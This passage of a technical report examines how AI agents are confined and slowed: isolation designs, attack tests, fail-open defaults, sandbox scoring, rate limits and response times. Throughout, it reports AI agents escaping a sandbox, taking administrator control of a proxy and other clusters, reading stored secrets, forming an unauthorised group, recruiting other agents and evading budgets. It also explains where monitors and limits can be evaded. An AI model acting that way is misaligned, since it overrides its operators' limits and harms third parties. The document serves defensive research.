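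It should be harder because the Airlock machine exposes much less to the agent. The package proxy in OpenAI's July case had user accounts, writable storage and administrative functions, all of which its clients could reach. Airlock's supervisor accepts no incoming connections from the workload machine. It connects out to the broker and treats whatever comes back as an untrusted request. The programs that read those requests could still contain mistakes, and Anthropic's experience suggests looking for them in custom code. Across its products, the widely used isolation software has been dependable, while the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. Airlock's code for files and connections is also new and lightly tested.

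The damage should be smaller because each agent has its own Airlock machine. An agent that took over its machine would get the credentials for its own task, but not a store of files shared with hundreds of other agents. It would not get an administrator account for the rest of the network unless somebody had supplied one. However, the machines all run the same software, so they would all share any flaw in it.

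| What the agent controls | What still holds | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The workload machine, including its kernel | Network and file rules, secrecy of the real credentials, the log | Anything the policy already permits |
| The host as well | The same protections, and the host can't read or forge traffic between the two machines | Delay or stop the work, and possibly leak some data through timing |
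| The Airlock machine | Log entries that the outside ledger has already accepted | Use the credentials, and contact anything the surrounding network allows |

If an attacker takes over the Airlock machine, the log is the only protection that still holds. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted records that a computer keeps about itself, because an attacker can alter them. Airlock's ledger addresses this by keeping a copy in a separate service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Investigators would have a record of every encrypted connection opened before the takeover, since none opens until the ledger confirms the record. They might lose records of the last few seconds of file activity, name lookups and unencrypted web requests, which don't wait for confirmation. Each entry holds at most eight kilobytes, so after a busy period the ledger may contain only a count of some records.

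A reliable log helps people understand a break-in but doesn't stop it. To stop one, the operator needs an independent firewall beyond the Airlock machine, like the one recommended for package proxies. If that firewall allows only the destinations in the agent's policy, Airlock is no longer a single point of failure.

Airlock's guarantees also exclude misuse of services that the policy allows, so the choice of permitted destinations matters as much as before. If OpenAI's agents had run under Airlock in July with permission to use the same shared package proxy, Airlock would have forwarded their requests to it. A strict rule on HTTP methods might have blocked some of the misuse, and the ledger would have recorded the connections, but the proxy would still have had its flaws and its own route to the internet.

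Airlock's two machines also share one processor, and firmware on that processor keeps them apart. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude attacks on the hardware and firmware from their analysis. A possible next step is to move the rules onto a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, as Nvidia does in a design called Sentry. An agent that gained control of a whole cluster, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July, might then still not control the hardware that holds the network rules. This would work only if the cluster's administrator accounts had no power over the card.

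### A related design, tested against attacks

Abdollahi and colleagues argue that Airlock is secure but report no attempts to break it. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran attacks against a design with a similar division of labour, in which a coding agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker outside its sandbox. The wording of a request can refer to something other than it appears to, so the broker identifies the exact file, program or destination the request would affect before deciding whether to allow it. Commey calls this object-bound confinement.

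| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| List of permitted tools and a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| Object-bound confinement | 2 |

The result for object-bound confinement depends partly on human review, because the broker also held 14 attacks for a person to approve or reject. If the person approved them all, up to 16 attacks could succeed. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't estimate how often people would approve an attack, but it does show how routine approval becomes.

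Commey's system also interfered with legitimate work. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. It was fast enough for most purposes, with a median delay of 4.0 milliseconds for a request that does nothing and an extra 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds for the programs measured. Commey built both the defence and the set of attacks, so the success rate may not hold against other people's attacks.

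The two prototypes protect against different failures. Commey's broker closely examines what a permitted request will do, but it relies on an ordinary kernel to keep the agent confined. Airlock is designed to withstand a compromise of the agent's kernel, but its network check covers little more than destination and method. An engineer could probably run a broker like Commey's inside an Airlock machine, but this would also bring the broker's delays and failed workflows.

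### Checking that the boundary is switched on

A well-designed sandbox gives no protection if nobody turns it on. In the tests that Irregular ran for several AI developers, agents had internet access when the developers believed they had none. A system that fails closed would have stopped the work when it detected that the protection was missing.

Many products do the opposite by default, because their users dislike interrupted jobs. GitLab lets customers run agents on its platform inside a sandbox built with Anthropic's open-source software. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if that software is missing or can't create the sandbox, the agent runs without it and the job log shows a warning. None of the customer's network rules then apply, and the agent can contact anything that the underlying machine can. The warning offers little protection when nobody is reading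 the log as the agent runs.

Administrators can change this with a setting that makes the job fail instead. Individual projects can't turn the setting off, but a project that supplies its own software image may be able to defeat it, because the check looks for the sandbox program by name and the project controls which program has that name. GitLab acknowledges that the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects. It suggests limiting outgoing traffic with a firewall on the machine that runs the jobs, which would work whether or not the sandbox had started.

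A separate GitLab feature governs which tools an agent may use. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* explains that the agent receives no tools if the service that supplies the rules keeps failing. But a tool is always allowed if nobody has written a rule for it, so an administrator who knew only that the feature fails closed when the rules are unavailable might expect more protection than there is.

Training systems especially need automatic checks because one configuration applies to so many sandboxes. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains small models to write software. Each attempt at a task has its own container, and up to 252 containers run at once on the same computer as the training. If this many containers share a network policy, one error in it affects all of them. The error could also spoil the training, since an agent with internet access might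 look up a published fix instead of learning to write one. Operators should therefore test the network at start-up and abort the run if the test fails.

A good start-up test for a network policy has to try both allowed and forbidden connections, because a broken network would pass a test that tried only forbidden ones. It should also try name lookups, and report to a program outside the sandbox that decides whether the agent may start. Such a test takes seconds, but it would not have caught the July failure at OpenAI, which involved a weakness in a service that the policy allowed. It also cannot detect changes made after start-up, so long runs need to repeat it.

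Airlock needs less of this checking because the agent's machine depends on the Airlock machine. The firmware connects the two only after confirming that each one's policy names the other. The agent's machine gets both its file system and its network through that connection, so without the Airlock machine it has no disk to start from and no network access. An operator can still load the wrong policy, and attestation reveals that only if somebody compares the token with the intended policy.

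### Scoring sandboxes

Customers who buy a sandbox usually have to rely on the seller's description of it. Several people have proposed scales for comparing products, including the seven-layer scheme that the head of Coder recommended after the July incident. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which sets out the scheme, scores each layer from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust it. A strength of 3 means the kernel enforces the limit and the program can't undo it, and a 4 means the thing to be protected isn't in the sandbox.

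The scores show gaps that a single label such as "secure" would hide. E2B's rented sandboxes get a 4 for separating the agent from the host, a 2 for the network and a 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secret the customer puts in the sandbox. georgebuilds says the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

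No product scores well on every layer, so the scheme encourages customers to combine products and take the higher score at each layer. For example, adding a tool called Warden to E2B raises the credentials score from 1 to 2. Taking the higher score is reasonable when the agent must get past both products, but wrong when the second product opens another route, because the agent can then choose the weaker route. Two products that rely on the same kernel may also fail together, which separate scores don't show.

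Singh and colleagues start from a claim someone wants to make about a system and apply the weakest-evidence rule described earlier across 15 dimensions. If an operator claims that agents can't reach the internet, an unexamined package proxy leaves that claim unsupported, however good the limits on memory use are. This approach makes systems harder to rank, but it is closer to the question an operator has to answer.

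The seven-layer scheme has a similar rule for particular threats. It treats data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. In TechRadar, the head of Coder used public information to score OpenAI's July environment and gave its network boundary a provisional 2. That score would have met the standard for the network layer even though the boundary failed, but his estimate of 0 or 1 for credentials would have failed the environment overall. He could not score some other layers because OpenAI had not published enough about them.

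Airlock would be hard to place on the same scale. Its workload machine has no network card, which the scheme counts as a 4, but its traffic leaves through a supervisor whose rules an operator can change, which sounds like a 2. Only the second score is relevant to the agent's transitive reach.

The Coder column also points out that the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or replacing stolen credentials. It adds that the scheme's record-keeping score doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person, so a product could score well and still take days to reveal a break-in.

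The scores also need checking. The first version covers 26 products and is still awaiting review by other practitioners, and nearly all of its scores come from reading documentation. The project supplies a probe that customers can run inside a sandbox to test the claims. A probe result would be better evidence than a score based on documentation, but it would describe only one configuration on the day of the test and would not reveal an unknown flaw in a permitted service.

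## Limiting how fast agents can act

A service that agents are allowed to contact can have an undiscovered flaw, so operators also need to limit how much agents can do before somebody stops them. An action-velocity ceiling is an enforced limit on how many consequential actions an agent or group of agents can take per unit of time. When a boundary failed at OpenAI in July 2026, the company took more than 11 days to notice. A ceiling may reduce the harm agents do before anyone notices such a failure, though it can't keep them inside a sandbox.

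The idea comes from work on computer viruses. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson pointed out that viruses spread far faster than people can respond. An infected machine tries to contact as many machines as possible, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. He therefore proposed an automatic limit on connections to new machines only. In an interview with ITBusiness.ca, he estimated that the Nimda virus attempted about 400 connections a second, compared with about one connection a second to different machines in normal use. Because the gap is so wide, a limit can slow a virus drastically while hardly affecting anyone's work.

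### What to count, and where

An agent can do harm in several ways, and each needs its own counter in a suitable place.

| What to count | Where to enforce the limit | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound requests | A firewall or gateway outside the sandbox | How much harm each request does |
| New destinations | A firewall beyond the proxy | Misuse of a destination already in use |
| Uses of a credential | The service that accepts it | Credentials the operator doesn't know about |
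| Writes and uploads | The storage server, or a gateway in front of it | The importance of what the agent writes |
| New processes | The host, if it handles the sandbox's system calls | Work inside a process that is already running |
| Reasoning tokens | The server that runs the model | Actions that need little reasoning |

A limit, like a network rule, is weak if the agent can take over the machine that enforces it. OpenAI's agents became administrators of their package proxy, so they could probably have changed any limit the proxy applied.

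A sandbox with a single egress route contacts only the proxy, so a ceiling on new destinations should count those that the proxy contacts. In normal work, that number should be close to zero. An allowlist on the proxy's own connections makes it exactly zero, so an operator who can write a complete list should use one instead of a ceiling. Ceilings are more useful for actions that an operator sometimes has to permit, such as uploads, logins and requests to unfamiliar websites.

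### Rate limits and token buckets

The simplest rate limit caps the number of actions in a fixed period, for example at 200 an hour, and resets the count when the period ends. An agent could take 200 actions just before the reset and another 200 just after it. A sliding window prevents this by counting the actions taken in the hour before each new one. *HiveMind* (2026), which schedules requests from many agents to a model provider, records the time of each request. When the count for the past minute reaches the limit, further requests wait until the oldest counted request is more than a minute old.

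Engineers often use a token bucket, an algorithm that allows short bursts of actions. Its tokens are permits to act, not the word fragments that language models process.

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* permits, and can never hold more than that.
2. New permits arrive at a steady rate *r*, and the system discards any that don't fit.
3. Each action uses up one permit. If none is left, the system delays or refuses the action.

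Over any period of length *t*, the most actions that can get through is

*b* + *rt*

With a bucket of 20 permits, a refill of three a minute, and one permit per action, agents can take 20 actions at once but no more than 200 in any hour. An operator can also require more permits for riskier actions, so that the limit affects those most. A routine package download might need no permits and an upload ten.

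### Budgets, cut-offs and approval

A total budget limits how much an agent may do in one run. To defend against attacks that make agents waste resources, the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) allows each run at most 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. Such a budget doesn't control speed, because an agent could make most of its calls at the start. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that help run computer networks, adds a budget for the risk of making a forbidden change and says budgets are "not only a cost-control device".

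An automatic cut-off, or circuit breaker, stops an agent when its actions fit a worrying pattern. Podala Narasimha's design triggers the breaker after repeated refusals under the security policy, repeated failures to repair the same thing, or a change that doesn't help, and then hands the case to a person. *SafeHarness* (2026) sets a threshold of 30% rule violations over an agent's last 20 actions.

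Refused requests are a particularly good trigger for a cut-off in a sandbox, because an agent that keeps requesting forbidden destinations is probably looking for a way out. After OpenAI rebuilt its proxy, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed about 35 hours before one succeeded. If agents made those attempts, a cut-off based on refusals could have given OpenAI more than a day's warning.

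*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions. Stopping the agent after such an action is too late, so the system has to hold the action until a person approves it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve everything, and recommends deciding where to require approval based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

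A gateway outside the sandbox is the natural place to enforce approvals. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact action and gives it an expiry time, so an agent can't reuse it for something else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests tracing which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and letting the rest continue. Companies are then less likely to drop approvals because of the delay.

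Checks of this kind can be fast when no person is involved. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a system from his own company that checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds. The system blocks the call if it can't find a valid policy. But the agent's runtime has to request the check, so the system gives no protection if an agent takes over the runtime. The specification also allows for referring decisions to a person, but the software did not yet do this.

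### How many actions happen before a stop

If agents act at a steady rate, the number of actions they take before somebody stops them is

actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Detection ends when an alert reaches someone who can act on it. That person then has to decide whether the alert is real and serious enough to stop the work. Halting the agents takes more time because there may be thousands of them on many machines.

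Suppose 1,200 agents each make one request a minute and the whole response takes an hour. That pace is unremarkable for a single agent, but together the agents make 72,000 requests before they stop. If a reviewer needs a minute to check each request, checking them all as they arrive would take 1,200 reviewers.

An operator can also work backwards from the number of actions it will tolerate. If it can accept 200 requests in that hour, the whole group may make about 3.3 a minute, or one per agent every six hours. The table shows how this limit changes with the response time. The last two rows use the time OpenAI took in July to act on an alert and the time it took to notice the problem.

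| Response time | Ceiling for the group, to allow 200 actions | Equal share for each of 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 a minute | One an hour |
| 1 hour | 3.3 a minute | One every 6 hours |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 0.6 a minute | One every 33 hours |
| 11.5 days | One every 83 minutes | One every 69 days |

No useful work could continue under the ceiling in the last row. A ceiling therefore complements a fast response but can't replace one.

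If the response takes time *T*, the token-bucket formula allows agents up to *b* + *rT* counted actions before the stop. The ceiling is therefore guaranteed to prevent only harm that needs more counted actions than that. With the 200-an-hour bucket described above and a one-hour response, it would prevent an attack that needs 1,000 requests, but not one that needs 50.

Operators seldom know how many actions an attack needs, so they must measure how quickly agents can do harm. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent. It specifies measuring under a realistic workload with many simultaneous runs, since a response that works for one agent may be too slow for a thousand.

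### Limits per agent do not bound a group

In July, about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in a little over five days. Together they averaged about 550 an hour, but each agent averaged only 58 in total, or about one every two hours. Most agents were active for only part of that time, so their real rates were higher. Even so, a limit of one message a minute would rarely have slowed any of them. With the example policy in Uchibeke's paper, 60 calls a minute per agent, 1,200 agents could make 72,000 calls a minute.

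Total budgets per agent have the same weakness. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also recounts how the founder of the message board got around its budget by handing over to a successor with more resources. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recruited others with little budget left, persuading them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. An agent close to its limit had less to lose, so individual budgets may have made some agents more useful to the group.

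*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes platform-wide limits, including on the number of sub-agents running at once, the rate of their calls to outside software and the resources they consume. Agents would also expire after a set time. Shutting down a coordinating agent would shut down its sub-agents, but this requires a known coordinator. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and formed a group without permission, so a useful limit would have had to cover every agent that shared the proxy.

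A group limit needs a shared counter, which is easy to build badly. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested limits on what agents spend on calls to a model. In one experiment, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. Each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so they spent 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials. When the program locked the counter during the check and reserved the money before the call, no trial exceeded the budget.

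The 30 trials were nearly identical because Khan had removed most of the randomness from the model's replies, so they amount to one clear demonstration of the mechanism. The mechanism isn't specific to money. If 1,200 agents checked an unlocked counter at the same moment, all 1,200 actions could pass a limit of 200.

Reserving units can also leave part of the budget unused. The program set aside 31 units for each call to be safe, so it admitted only one agent when the budget would have covered two. A group ceiling also lets one busy agent use up everyone's allowance, which could spoil an evaluation for the others. Operators can reduce this problem by keeping individual limits under the group limit.

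### Response times in July, and OpenAI's new targets

In July, about 11.5 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Detection took about 98% of the company's total response time. On 27 June, staff had seen some of the misuse but advised that the run could continue, so the problem then was the decision.

After regaining access, the agents took about 88 hours to run their first command on a Hugging Face machine. A response within a day would probably have prevented the break-in, even without a limit on how fast the agents could act. They then went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a company that takes a day to respond would act only after that stage was over.

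OpenAI has since set targets for its monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when uncertainty did not lead to a pause.

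Together the two targets allow about an hour, plus the time needed to halt the agents. On 19 July, the same timetable would have led to a pause by about 13:03, an hour after the alert and before agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company has reported testing that claim. The targets are measured from the moment the system detects something, so they don't limit how long misconduct can go undetected.

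Two faster mechanisms were still in development when OpenAI published its report in August. One would end an evaluation automatically if paged staff didn't respond within a short time. The other would let staff halt all work of a given kind across the company, such as every run of one evaluation. In the September escape through name lookups, detection took only about 15 minutes, and most of the delay came from deciding to halt the work and then halting it.

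*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) treats the time people take to review and fix a problem as a period in which control has passed to the agents. It notes that monitors that can block actions usually block them one at a time, so an agent can keep looking for a way around them. Long reviews may also lead companies to let AI systems shut down jobs on their own. That would save time, but a model could then stop other people's work and perhaps leave a misbehaving agent running.

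Parts of an automated incident response still take time. *AIR* (2026), a system that handles incidents caused by agents, recognised incidents in a small fraction of the agent's running time, but typically took about as long as the run itself to contain and repair them.

### Longer reasoning and more probing

In its July evaluations, OpenAI compared agents with different allowances of reasoning tokens and found that agents that worked longer also probed the sandbox more and used the message board more.

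This finding is a reason to limit reasoning as well as actions, but it has more than one explanation. A model that runs for longer has more chances to come across a message board, even if it is no more inclined to misbehave at any moment. The effect of the reasoning allowance is also hard to separate from the effect of task difficulty.

A tight cap would defeat one purpose of the evaluation, which was to find the most a model can do. An operator could instead release a large allowance in instalments and check for refused requests or other signs of probing before each one. The model could still use its full allowance, but an agent that had started looking for a way out would face a check before receiving more.

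The operator has to count reasoning on the server that runs the model. Khan warns that an ordinary limit on output length doesn't cover the hidden reasoning some commercial models produce, so customers need the provider's own controls.

### Harms that pass under a ceiling

A rate limit can fail to prevent harm because a single action can be enough to cause it. During a test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 published a single package that ran on 15 real systems. A limit of one upload a day would have allowed this, and only a ban or an approval step would have stopped it. A single command can also start a program on an outside machine, where the sandbox's rate limits don't apply.

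A rate limit gives only partial protection against the theft of stored secrets. At 200 reads an hour, agents would have needed almost five hours to read the 956 entries they read on 19 July. That limit might therefore have protected many of the entries, if the service that stored them had enforced it. But the entries included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and reading those alone could have done serious damage.

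Slow activity can also do great harm. A limit of 200 actions an hour allows 4,800 a day. Hugging Face's records of the attack show more than that on only one of the five days, 11 July, with 7,677 actions. The records are incomplete, and an hourly limit would have caught some shorter bursts that don't show up in daily totals. Still, much of the attack could have continued at its actual pace. Unlike Nimda, the agents did not have to act hundreds of times a second to spread, so there is far less room to set a limit between normal and harmful rates.

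Legitimate work comes in bursts. If 1,200 agents start together and each makes ten package requests, that is 12,000 in total. At a limit of 200 an hour, the last agent would wait 60 hours for its software. An operator who set this limit would soon raise it until it offered no protection.

Williamson's solution was to limit only unusual activity, which suits a package proxy well. Ordinary clients download files but never need to write any, so an operator can leave downloads unlimited and allow almost no writes. In July, just over 50 agents sent more than a thousand messages within a few hours of the board's first message. Every message was a write to the proxy's storage, so even a generous limit on writes could have triggered an alert that evening.

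### What has been tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether limiting how fast agents can act helps contain them. Such an experiment would run the same agents in the same flawed sandbox under different speed limits and compare how much harm they did before they were stopped.

The closest studies don't directly measure the effect of limiting how fast agents can act. In Khan's trials, a well-built counter kept agents within a budget, while five widely used set-ups overspent in all 30 of their trials. But those agents were only spending money and had no reason to get around the limit. *SafeHarness* allows 50 calls to each tool, but this cap is one part of a larger package of defences, so the results can't be credited to it.

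In Uchibeke's live test, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The policies differed in what they allowed the agent to do, so the result supports limiting permissions more than limiting speed. The simulation by Ozer and colleagues includes a stage in which the agent keeps its access long enough to act, but it has no variable for how fast the agent acts.

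The relationship between rate, response time and number of actions is arithmetic and doesn't have to be tested by experiment, but how agents respond to a rate limit is still unknown. They might give up, use their few permitted actions more carefully, or look for a route where actions aren't counted.
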